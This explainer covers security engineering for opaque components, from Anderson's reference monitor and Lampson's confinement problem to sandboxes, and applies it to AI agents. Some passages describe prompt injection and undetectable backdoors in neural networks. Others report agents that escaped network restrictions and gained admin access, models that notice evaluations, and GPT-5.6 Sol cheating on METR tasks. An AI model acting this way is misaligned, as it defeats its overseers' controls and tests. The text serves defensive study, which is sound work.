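# Security engineering for components whose internals are not understood

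## What is an opaque component, and how do security engineers treat one?

Security engineering is the practice of building systems that keep to their rules when parts fail or people attack them. Many of those parts are opaque components, which means the system's users cannot read or do not understand their inner workings. Examples include closed-source programs, processors with undocumented internal code, many libraries that programmers download from public collections, and AI models. Engineers have always relied on such parts, and over some fifty years they have developed ways to limit the harm a part can do, whatever goes on inside it.

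Much of the early work came from the US Air Force, which around 1970 wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It could not vouch for all the users. It could not vouch for the operating system either, because outside manufacturers wrote it.

### Why nobody understands the inside

The simplest reason a component is opaque is commercial. A vendor sells the program in the form the machine runs and withholds the human-readable source code.

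A component's size can also make it opaque, even when its source is open. Operating systems in the early 1970s had 100,000 instructions or more. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, a report to the Air Force, Anderson (1972) thought it virtually impossible to validate the design of a system that large, let alone every path it might take while running, and current operating systems are far larger.

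The origin of the code also matters. The report's first volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), discusses trap doors, hidden entrances that let someone who knows the trigger suspend the security controls. Anderson concluded that if the manufacturer maintains the software, the customer has no way to certify that nobody has inserted one. Anderson proposed having people with security clearances write the critical parts in a guarded environment, which an air force can perhaps do but a firm buying office software cannot.

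Neural networks are opaque because nobody wrote their behaviour down. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs score well, and the developers can read all of those numbers without learning what the model will do with a new input. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes such behaviour as probabilistic and often not fully interpretable; the same prompt can yield different outputs on different runs. Somebody at a software vendor can, in principle, find out why a conventional program did what it did, but there may be nobody who can explain what a neural network did.

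### A document converter and three threats

For example, a company might accept customers' contracts, invoices and scanned forms through its website and use a closed-source program on its server to convert each upload to a PDF. The program only needs to read one file and write another. But on an ordinary server, a program inherits the rights of the account that starts it, and those rights may cover every other customer's documents, the file with the database password, and connections to the accounting system and the internet. Without restrictions, the converter could send the whole archive to a stranger, change the amounts on invoices, or serve as a foothold for attacks on other machines.

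The converter may simply be faulty. For example, a bug might make it overwrite the wrong file or merge pages from two customers' contracts. A faulty program stops when it hits a barrier rather than searching for a way around it.

An outsider may have taken over the component. A file converter, for example, interprets complicated files from strangers, and a file built to exploit a mistake in the converter can make it run an attacker's code with the converter's rights. The attacker can then use that code to look for ways through the barrier around the converter.

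The converter may also harm its owner without anyone breaking in, because the vendor, or a single employee there, built it to do so. Such a program can pass every trial and do its damage a year later.

An engineer who knows that a system is protected against accidents still knows little about its protection against the other two threats. Anderson found that operating systems of the time gave limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against deliberate ones, since their designers had assumed a benign environment. A good barrier, however, works whatever the cause of the violation. Anderson chose the term "malicious user" to avoid arguments over whether someone was a foreign agent or a disgruntled employee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, similarly argues that security rules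 for AI should hold whether a forbidden action results from outside manipulation, model error or a misaligned objective.

### Trusted, trustworthy and the reference monitor

Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure can break the security policy, the rules for what each person and component may do. They call it trustworthy if it will not fail. The unrestrained converter becomes trusted when someone installs it, even though nobody has shown it to be trustworthy.

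The trusted parts together make up the trusted computing base, or TCB. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, that enforce the policy. Engineers often use the term more broadly, for everything that must work correctly for the policy to hold. The broader definition includes the unrestrained converter, even though it protects nothing, and the engineers' task is to remove it from the TCB.

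A reference monitor enforces the policy by checking every request a component makes against it. In Anderson's version, the policy is a table. Each row stands for a subject (a user or a program), each column stands for an object (such as a file or a device), and each cell lists the kinds of access that subject has to that object. The converter's row would list "read" under the current upload, "write" under the output file, and nothing anywhere else.

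Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must always be invoked. If some programs run with the checks suspended, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a component that can rewrite the monitor can grant itself anything.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

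A Honeywell computer of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program used a disk by calling the operating system, most of which ran with that check turned off. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and teams of testers had already broken into it.

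So engineers who use a reference monitor still need to understand some code, but it belongs to a small, readable component instead of a large one that nobody can read. The monitor also depends on hardware that works properly and a reliable way of identifying users, and Anderson left both outside the concept.

### The confinement problem

Access checks do not remove every risk, because the converter has to read the documents it converts. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers this situation, in which a customer runs someone else's proprietary program, the "service", on confidential data. The customer can see wrong outputs if the service does its job badly, but generally sees no sign if it passes the data to the service's owner. The confinement problem is how to prevent the service from transmitting information to any program except its caller.

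Lampson listed the leaks he could think of and sorted them into three classes. Storage channels are places the service can write to and an unconfined program can read from. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as its bill. Covert channels carry information though nobody meant them for communication. The table applies the list to the document converter.

| Leak | Lampson's class | The converter's version |
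|---|---|---|
| Memory kept between calls | Storage | Text from one contract turns up in a PDF that the vendor later requests |
| Permanent file | Storage | A copy lands in a folder that the vendor's support staff can open |
| Temporary file | Storage | The vendor's update program reads a scratch file before the conversion ends |
| Message to another program | Storage | The converter hands text to the vendor's licence checker on the same server |
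| The bill | Legitimate | The page count for the monthly invoice encodes a few bits |
| File locks | Storage | The converter opens and closes files in a pattern that another program can detect |
| System load | Covert | The converter varies its use of the processor, and another program measures the slowdown |

Later writers usually count the file-lock trick as covert too, which fits the plain meaning of the term better.

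Total isolation, in which the program keeps no memory between calls and calls no other program, would solve the problem. But even a request to the operating system counts as a call, so almost nothing useful can run this way. Lampson's more practical rule lets a confined program call others that are either trusted or also confined. For the legitimate and covert channels, he proposed masking, in which the caller decides what goes into the channel and the operating system enforces the decision, for instance by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk accesses. Masking can be inefficient, so a customer who will accept some leakage can settle for a limit on each channel's capacity.

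How well such a limit protects a secret depends on the secret's size. At one bit per second, a one-gigabyte document archive would take about 250 years to leak, while a 256-bit encryption key would leak in under five minutes. The limit also applies only to channels that someone has found, and Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

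### Principles for systems that will have flaws

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that no one knew how to build a system without flaws, and they offered design principles that make flaws fewer and less serious.

Least privilege means giving a component only the authority its task needs. The converter needs only to read one input file and write one output file. Complete mediation extends Anderson's "always invoked" requirement to the whole system, so every request for a protected resource must be checked, including during start-up and recovery. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The same weakness now appears in AI systems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote with agencies from the United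 States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a customer-support system that checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who arrives later can use the old approval.

Economy of mechanism means keeping protection machinery small and simple, because ordinary use never exercises the forbidden paths and so never reveals the mistakes in them. Fail-safe defaults mean that access is denied unless someone has granted it. Mistakes in such a scheme tend to block legitimate access, which users complain about, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through unnoticed. Least common mechanism means sharing as little machinery as possible between users, since anything they share is a potential path for information. A single converter process that handles every customer's uploads breaks this principle.

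Saltzer and Schroeder took two further ideas from physical security and warned that they fit computers badly. One is work factor, the resources needed to defeat a mechanism compared with those the attacker has. It is easy to calculate for guessing a password but very hard to estimate for finding an unknown bug. The other is compromise recording, which means ensuring that a successful break-in leaves a trace. A thief who breaks into a filing cabinet damages it, but a clever intruder in a computer can erase the record of the break-in.

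### The same job given to an AI agent

Suppose the company now replaces the converter with an AI agent, which is an AI model that can use tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a mailbox. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the pattern as a model calling tools in a loop. The company might instruct the agent to convert each upload to PDF and deal with any that fail. The agent can repair a damaged file, fetch a missing font or write to the customer for a better scan, but these tasks require far more authority than the converter had.

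The agent is also easier to take over than the old converter, because an attacker needs only a well-chosen sentence rather than a programming error. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the agent reads, and the agent obeys it as an instruction. David C's December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it for interview. In the company's case, a hidden line in an invoice could ask the agent to email the previous customer's contract. The old converter would have printed that line in the PDF. Databases once had a similar confusion of data with commands, which programmers fixed by sending the two separately. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a fix, because a language model makes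 no inherent distinction between instructions and data.

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its operator did not intend, without an outside attacker causing it to. Mild cases look much like faults. ASD gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a similarly mundane real case from August 2026, in which an assistant booking gym classes in Australia changed the booking system without approval and removed another customer from a waiting list. The AI developer Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for something closer to opposition, where a model goes against the user's instructions for a motive of its own, such as protecting another model.

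The most serious incident so far falls between these. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, got around network restrictions while pursuing their evaluation tasks. They compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No external attacker directed them. A barrier that only stops accidents would not have been enough, whether or not one calls the agents' behavior misalignment.

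*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places the model outside the TCB, as an operating system does with an ordinary program, and treats it as a possible attacker of the TCB. Relying on the model's training to refuse harmful requests would put the model inside the TCB, and Christodorescu and colleagues object that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to find. Good training still helps, because it leaves less for the other defences to stop. The policy carries over less easily, because the converter's policy fits in one row of Anderson's table and "deal with any that fail" has no obvious row.

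### Restrict, check, watch, and plan for failure

Engineers combine four measures because any one of them can fail. The first is to limit the component's authority. The converter runs in a sandbox, which restricts what the code inside it can read, change and contact. Egress control sets which outside systems a sandboxed program may contact and how. The converter can be barred from contacting any, but an agent that has to write to customers needs exceptions, and every exception is a possible way out of the sandbox. ASD advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

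A component's attack surface is the set of interfaces through which it can be attacked or can attack others. Each interface needs a check, including the one through which finished PDFs leave. For agents, David C puts more weight on fixed, non-AI limits on actions than on filters for suspicious text, because an attacker can rephrase a sentence endlessly.

The converter is simple to monitor. It never needs the network, so any attempt to connect should raise an alarm. An agent is harder to monitor because its normal behaviour varies with the task. David C suggests logging failed tool calls, since attackers will probably need several tries to get an injection to work.

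Engineers who plan for failure start by assuming that the component will at some point do harm anyway. Compartmentalization divides a system into isolated parts so that the failure of one does not give control of the others. It keeps the accounting system out of the converter's reach. In a July 2026 notice, ASD (2026) recommended overlapping layers of control for the same reason. The joint guidance, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, tells organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The gym lacked reversibility because the agent could not undo the removal from the waiting list. For the document company, reversibility means keeping every original upload in storage that neither the converter nor the agent can write to.

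## Can inspection or testing show that an opaque component is safe?

All of these measures cost money and inconvenience people, so the document company might prefer to check the converter once and trust it. An expert could examine the converter's code, or the company could run thousands of files through it and look for mistakes. Either check can find problems, but showing that none are left is much harder, and usually impossible if the vendor has deliberately hidden something.

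### What Rice's theorem rules out

No inspection tool can correctly report, for every possible program, whether that program ever sends a document to the internet. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, meaning which outputs it produces for which inputs, rather than how it is written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no algorithm can always finish and correctly determine whether any given program has the property.

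Any program P can be wrapped in a second program that runs P, discards its output and then emails the archive to a stranger. The second program sends the email only if P finishes. A perfect email checker could therefore be used to determine whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine that for every program.

The theorem rules out any single method that works on all programs, but a person can still prove something about a particular program. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues describe a machine-checked proof that some 8,700 lines of C match their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. Automatic tools can also work if their users accept some inconclusive results or some rejections of harmless programs. A vendor can write a program to be easy to check, or supply a proof with it. Most of these options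 need the vendor's help, which the buyer of a closed-source converter doesn't have.

A neural network with inputs of a fixed size performs a fixed number of calculations and always finishes, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In principle, a checker could try every input. But Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every case as networks grow. The theorem is relevant to AI agents, because an agent calls its model in a loop and can write and run new programs.

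A proof also needs a specification of what to prove. seL4 has one, but nobody has one for the agent's instruction to "deal with any that fail".

### A trap that is not in the source code

Suppose the vendor relents and hands over the converter's source. The company still runs the binary, the machine-readable version, and a program called a compiler produced that binary from the source. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler can add a trap that appears in nobody's source code. The attack has four steps:

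1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the system's login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account. Anyone who reads the compiler's source at this point can see the change.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which takes effect when the compiler compiles itself and inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
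4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean. But whenever someone uses the installed compiler to build a new one from the clean source, the new one contains both tricks, so reading source code will never reveal them. The idea came from the same Air Force circles as Anderson's reports. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) cites Karger and Schell's 1974 security evaluation of the Multics operating system alongside Thompson's lecture.

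*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a test for Thompson's trick that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The inspector first uses this second compiler, T, to compile the source of the suspect compiler, A. The result, X, has different bytes from A because T generates code in its own style, but it should behave as A's source describes. The inspector then uses X to compile A's source again, which produces Y. If A does only what its source describes, then A and Y both come from compiling that source with a compiler that behaves as the source describes, so they should match bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's trick, they differ.

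The second compiler, T, only needs to be free of tricks aimed at A's source, even if it is untrustworthy in other ways. An attacker who can't predict which second compiler an inspector will pick would have to corrupt all the likely ones. Wheeler formally proved the method and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that someone had deliberately corrupted. The method requires that compiling the same source twice gives the same bytes.

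Many ordinary programs do not compile to the same binary every time, because their build tools insert the time of day or process files in a random order. Developers of reproducible builds remove these differences, so that anyone with the same source and tools gets an identical binary. Several organisations can then build the program separately and compare results. If an attacker has corrupted one build machine, its binary will differ from the others.

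Both methods show that a binary matches its source. If the trap is in the source, everybody reproduces it faithfully.

### What Britain learned from Huawei's source code

Britain is one of the few buyers that have been able to make a vendor reveal its source code. In 2010 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, where staff with UK security clearances examined the code of equipment for British networks. An oversight board led by government officials published yearly reports on the results.

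In 2018 alone, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. The board's 2019 report describes a mobile base station whose software contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and 304 partial copies of 14 versions. Some of the versions were old and had publicly known flaws. Network operators can respond to such findings by demanding fixes or by restricting the equipment until it is fixed.

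The board couldn't tell ministers that the equipment was safe. Its 2018 report offered only "limited assurance" that the risks to national security had been dealt with, and the later reports kept that wording. One reason was Huawei's irregular build process, which prevented HCSEC from confirming that the source code it was reading was the code running in British networks. Reproducible builds address this problem. The board added that the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state. That judgement covers only the defects HCSEC found, and in code this untidy an engineer could disguise a deliberate backdoor as a mistake.

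In July 2020 the British government ordered Huawei equipment out of the country's 5G networks. American sanctions were about to cut Huawei off from its usual chips, and officials expected that they would no longer be able to manage the risk once Huawei switched to replacements. The order was not based on the discovery of a backdoor.

### How much a clean test run proves

Testing measures a component's behaviour without examining its code. Suppose the company converts n documents and finds no errors. If each conversion fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean conversions is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that gives a clean run at least a 5% chance satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also works when n counts hours of operation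 without failure.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| At most one bad conversion in 1,000 | 3,000 documents |
| At most one in a million | 3 million documents |
| At most one failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years |
| At most one failure in 10^9 hours | 3 × 10^9 hours, or some 340,000 years |

The last row is the traditional target for systems whose failure could bring down an airliner. Testing for it would take about 340 years, even with a thousand identical computers running in parallel. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that no practical amount of testing can show that a system meets this target. They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote on the output. The calculated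 reliability is high enough only if the versions fail independently, and checking that assumption would take as much testing as measuring the system's reliability directly.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone with no prior opinion about a program who has watched it run for a time t₀ without failure should put the chance that it survives a further time t at t₀/(t₀ + t). Without other evidence, a year free of failures therefore justifies only even odds on another such year. They doubted that other evidence could raise those odds to the level that ultrahigh dependability requires.

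For a document converter, though, the first row may be good enough. A company can test 3,000 documents in an afternoon and tolerate one bad conversion in a thousand. The rule holds only if the test documents resemble the ones customers send and someone notices each error. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the vendor ships an update.

These tests don't help against a hidden trigger. Suppose the vendor built the converter to copy out the archive whenever a document contains one particular 64-bit value. There are 2^64 possible values, about 1.8 × 10^19, and a tester trying a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A thousand machines would cut that to seven months, so a careful vendor would choose a 128-bit value. Random testing would almost certainly miss the trigger too. If a trillion random documents cause no failure, the rule of three puts the failure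 rate at no more than 3 in a trillion. That bound is correct for random documents, but it doesn't apply to the vendor, who can deliberately send a document containing the trigger.

### Cars that behaved well in the laboratory

A component that can detect when it is being tested can behave safely only during tests, even without a secret trigger. Volkswagen Group diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their engine software cleaned the exhaust properly during a test and much less thoroughly on the road.

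In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag and colleagues analysed car engine software that detected emissions tests. Regulators ran these tests on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. The Volkswagen software tracked the distance the car had covered since starting and compared it with the distance expected under the official schedules. If the two stopped matching, the software switched the engine to its normal, dirtier mode. The researchers also found a cruder device in a Fiat Chrysler car, a timer that cut back part of the emissions control once the engine had run longer than a standard test lasts. They then wrote a tool to search for the Volkswagen code and found it in more than 400 of about 900 versions of the engine software, spanning eight years.

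Laboratory tests could not have exposed any of this, no matter how often regulators repeated them. The first clear evidence came in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University drove cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The manufacturer could predict the official test, but it couldn't make its cars run clean on every road without giving up whatever it gained by cheating. Inspection also worked, but only after the road tests had given people a reason to inspect the cars and some idea of what to look for.

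### Backdoors that inspectors cannot find

A patient inspector may find the suspicious code in a conventional program. In a neural network, the inspector has billions of numbers to examine, and a dishonest trainer can sometimes hide a backdoor among them so that inspection provably cannot find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, say in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

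Their first construction defeats testing by using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The firm adds a check to the model that treats part of each application as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the firm wants. Otherwise it works normally. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree. This requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on them. An inspector with the weights might still notice the signature check, because the construction isn't designed to hide it.

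The second construction defeats inspection, for a simple type of network with one hidden layer. Honest training starts by drawing random weights from a bell curve. The dishonest trainer follows the same procedure on the same data but draws the weights from a distribution with a faint repeating pattern along a secret direction, s. Adding the key to an input flips the model's answer. To detect the pattern, an inspector would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which gives the solver many pairs (y, z) and asks whether each z is just random or satisfies

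z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where y is a random vector, γ sets how fast the pattern repeats and e is a little noise. Solving CLWE is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. That assumption still stands. Nobody has published an efficient algorithm for the problem on arbitrary lattices, on an ordinary computer or a quantum one, although nobody has proved that none exists.

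Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that people without the key to this backdoor can efficiently find input changes that work at least as well as those made with the key. The backdoor therefore stays hidden but gives its owner no special power. Their own construction does give the owner an advantage, in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The owner can use a secret to create two very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same, which could, for example, produce a false match. When the layer compresses strongly, the altered and honest networks are so close statistically that no algorithm can reliably tell them apart, whatever its computing power. The construction needs a cryptographic assumption only to ensure that outsiders can't exploit the same weakness.

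These are restricted types of network, but Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, attack image classifiers of the kinds people download and use. They add a faint signal to some of the weights and cover it with random noise. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where guessing scores 0. The backdoor worked on more than 93% of triggered images in one standard collection, but accuracy on normal images fell by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, which an alert buyer might notice. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of spotting a faint signal that affects only a few of many coordinates. It compares the backdoored model with a clean copy with the same kind of noise added, so it doesn't address whether an inspector could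 detect tampering from the noise itself.

Whether a defender can recover a backdoor's trigger rule depends partly on how the attacker planted it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The model then has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too, and if the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. Consistent with this, in experiments on four language models the attack and the reconstruction either both succeeded or both failed.

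That is reassuring about outsiders who slip text into a model's training data, but less so about vendors, who also control the random numbers and the weights. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which defenders usually don't have before an attack.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest neutralising backdoors without finding them, for instance by adding random noise to every input so that a tiny, precise change no longer triggers the backdoor. A trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that still works. A client could also make the trainer prove that it ran the agreed training procedure, but the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. This doesn't help a client who hires the trainer for its expertise and so has no procedure of its own to specify.

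### Models that notice they are in a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write their test detector, but a language model can learn to distinguish tests from real work without anyone intending it, since test scenarios often look artificial. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the company's newest models in November, is the latest to report signs of this. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the report as finding more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. He expects that without a change of course, future versions will always detect when they are being tested. That is a guess, but if it is right, tests will only show developers how a model behaves when it has detected a test.

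A model's output may not reveal a suspicion that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built by researchers at Anthropic to translate activations, the numbers inside a model as it works, into ordinary text. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the match, the more information the description must contain. When they used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". Because the training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, and these are not always true, the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

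Recognising a test isn't misbehaviour, and a model that recognises one may behave as it would have anyway. But the rule of three needs tests that look like real use to the component, and the developer can't be sure that these tests do. One response is the road test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes an attempt to forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating the work that the company's staff give its coding agent.

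Capable agents can also interfere with the measurement. When the evaluation group METR (2026) tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performs software tasks, the result depended heavily on how the group detected and counted cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The document company would have a similar problem if it scored its agent on the number of successful conversions and the agent could access the scoring program.

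Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing, but the two best-known industrial teams have both scaled back that ambition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a turn at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully understanding a network's mechanisms to work that should help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. A complete account of the mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that turn activations into text are going better, and Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on them, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

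The need for inspection is still growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read that reasoning may miss more. Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that the difficulty of inspecting language models is permanent. A language model calculates with numbers and uses words only for its input and output, so any translation of the calculation into words can lose information, and a defence that depends on the translation can never be completely sound. Better tools may make the loss small, but nobody yet knows how to measure it in a deceptive model.

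### What checking is still good for

Most failures come from ordinary faults rather than sabotage, and testing finds those faults with little effort. The document company should run its 3,000 documents and also try fuzzing, which means feeding the program many random or damaged inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzing finds many of the mistakes that an outsider could use to take over the converter, so the vendor can fix them. Researchers have even used it on processors.

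Inspection is often more useful after something has gone wrong, when people know what to look for. Contag's team could search 900 software versions once they had found the defeat device in one. Lindsey cites the investigation of real incidents as one of the main reasons for the shift at Anthropic, because those investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Inspection and testing also work much better on the barrier than on the component behind it. The reference monitor can be small, with published source code, reproducible builds, and perhaps even a proof of correctness. The company can also test whether the barrier keeps the converter off the internet by running its own program in the converter's place and having it try every kind of connection the system offers. The result doesn't depend on what the vendor put in the converter.

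## How does a sandbox confine a program that nobody has read?

A sandbox can work because a program by itself can only calculate and change its own memory. To open a file, contact another machine or start another program, it has to make a request to the kernel, the central part of the operating system. These requests are called system calls, and Linux has about 350 kinds. An engineer who controls them controls what the converter can do to the rest of the server, whatever its code contains.

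When the converter opens a customer's upload, four things happen:

1. The converter writes the file's name somewhere in its own memory.
2. It puts a few numbers into the processor's registers, including the number of the "open" call and the memory address of the name, and executes an instruction that hands control to the kernel.
3. The kernel reads the name, finds the file and checks whether the converter's account may use it.
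4. The kernel returns a small number, a file descriptor, which the converter quotes in every later request to read that file.

On an ordinary server, the check in step 3 tests only the account's rights, so the kernel may also open the database password file for a hijacked converter.

### Filtering the calls

An early sandbox, Janus, dealt with almost exactly this problem. In *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996) worried about the document viewers that web browsers started automatically to open files from strangers. One viewer, ghostscript, had more than 60,000 lines of code and implemented a full programming language with access to the user's files.

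Janus is a separate program that uses a debugging facility of the Solaris operating system. When the viewer tries to open a file, Solaris pauses the viewer and wakes Janus, which looks up the file name in a policy and either lets the call proceed or makes it fail. Calls that no rule allows also fail. Janus doesn't check reads and writes, because the viewer can only read through a descriptor from an approved "open". Janus makes so few checks that Goldberg and colleagues measured no significant slowdown when they displayed films and documents. It had about 2,100 lines of code, few enough for a person to read, although its users still had to trust all of Solaris.

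A monitor outside the kernel has to duplicate much of the kernel's state. For example, it must track a program's current folder, because a relative file name can refer to a different file after the program changes folders. In *Application Sandboxing* (2020), Krzyzanowski also describes a timing problem, in which conditions change after the monitor approves a request but before the kernel acts on it. Another part of the program can alter the file name in that interval, because the name is stored in the program's own memory. Complete mediation then fails even though the monitor checked every request.

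The Linux kernel has a system call filter called seccomp. Once the filter is on, a program cannot remove it, and it also applies to any program that program starts. Seccomp checks only the numbers in the registers. When a program opens a file, the register holds the memory address of the file name, and Krzyzanowski explains that seccomp can't follow that address to read the name. It can therefore block every "open" but cannot distinguish a customer's upload from the password file. One solution is a small launcher that opens the upload and the output file itself, passes the two descriptors to the converter and then forbids all further opens. The first version of seccomp, from 2005, permitted little more than reading and writing files that were already open. A converter that needs to load a font halfway through would fail under such a rule.

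Newer Linux kernels can enforce rules about folders through a feature called Landlock. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock with seccomp to confine the commands that AI agents run on programmers' computers. The kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders a command may read. A supervisor process handles rules that depend on details known only while the command runs, such as where a network connection leads. It copies each request once, then checks and carries out that copy, so later changes to the program's memory have no effect. The supervisor can also tighten the rules partway through a job. For example, it can allow network access while a software package is being installed and withdraw it when testing begins, since tests usually don't need the network.

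Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's start, a delay that matters for agents because they may run dozens of short commands a minute. A database server ran inside it at its normal speed. But the confined program still uses the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats they defend against.

### Containers

A container changes what names refer to for the processes inside it. The kernel gives these processes their own namespaces, which are separate views of the file system, the process list and the network. If the converter in a container tries to open the database password file, the kernel looks in the container's file system, where the file doesn't exist. A second kernel feature, control groups, limits how much memory and processor time the container can use.

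Containers add very little overhead because the host's kernel does its usual work with a few extra lookups. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer (2021) found in *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* that programs in containers run at close to normal speed.

Containers also share the host's whole kernel. Docker, the best-known container software, blocks 44 system calls by default (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, 2020) and allows the other 300 or so. Each allowed call runs kernel code, and a flaw in that code could give the converter control of the host. The kernel is therefore part of the TCB, and it is far too big to meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse and test the monitor completely.

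### A second kernel

Google's gVisor puts another kernel, called the Sentry, between the program and the host. Google Cloud describes the Sentry as an ordinary process without special rights, written in a language that prevents many memory errors. gVisor redirects the converter's "open" call to the Sentry, which cannot open files on the host either and sends the request to a helper process, the Gofer. The Gofer opens the file if the policy permits and passes back a handle. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) explains that gVisor's engineers denied the Sentry "open" and the call that creates network connections because attackers often exploit them. An attacker who exploits a bug in the Sentry controls only a process with few rights and still has to get past the host's kernel.

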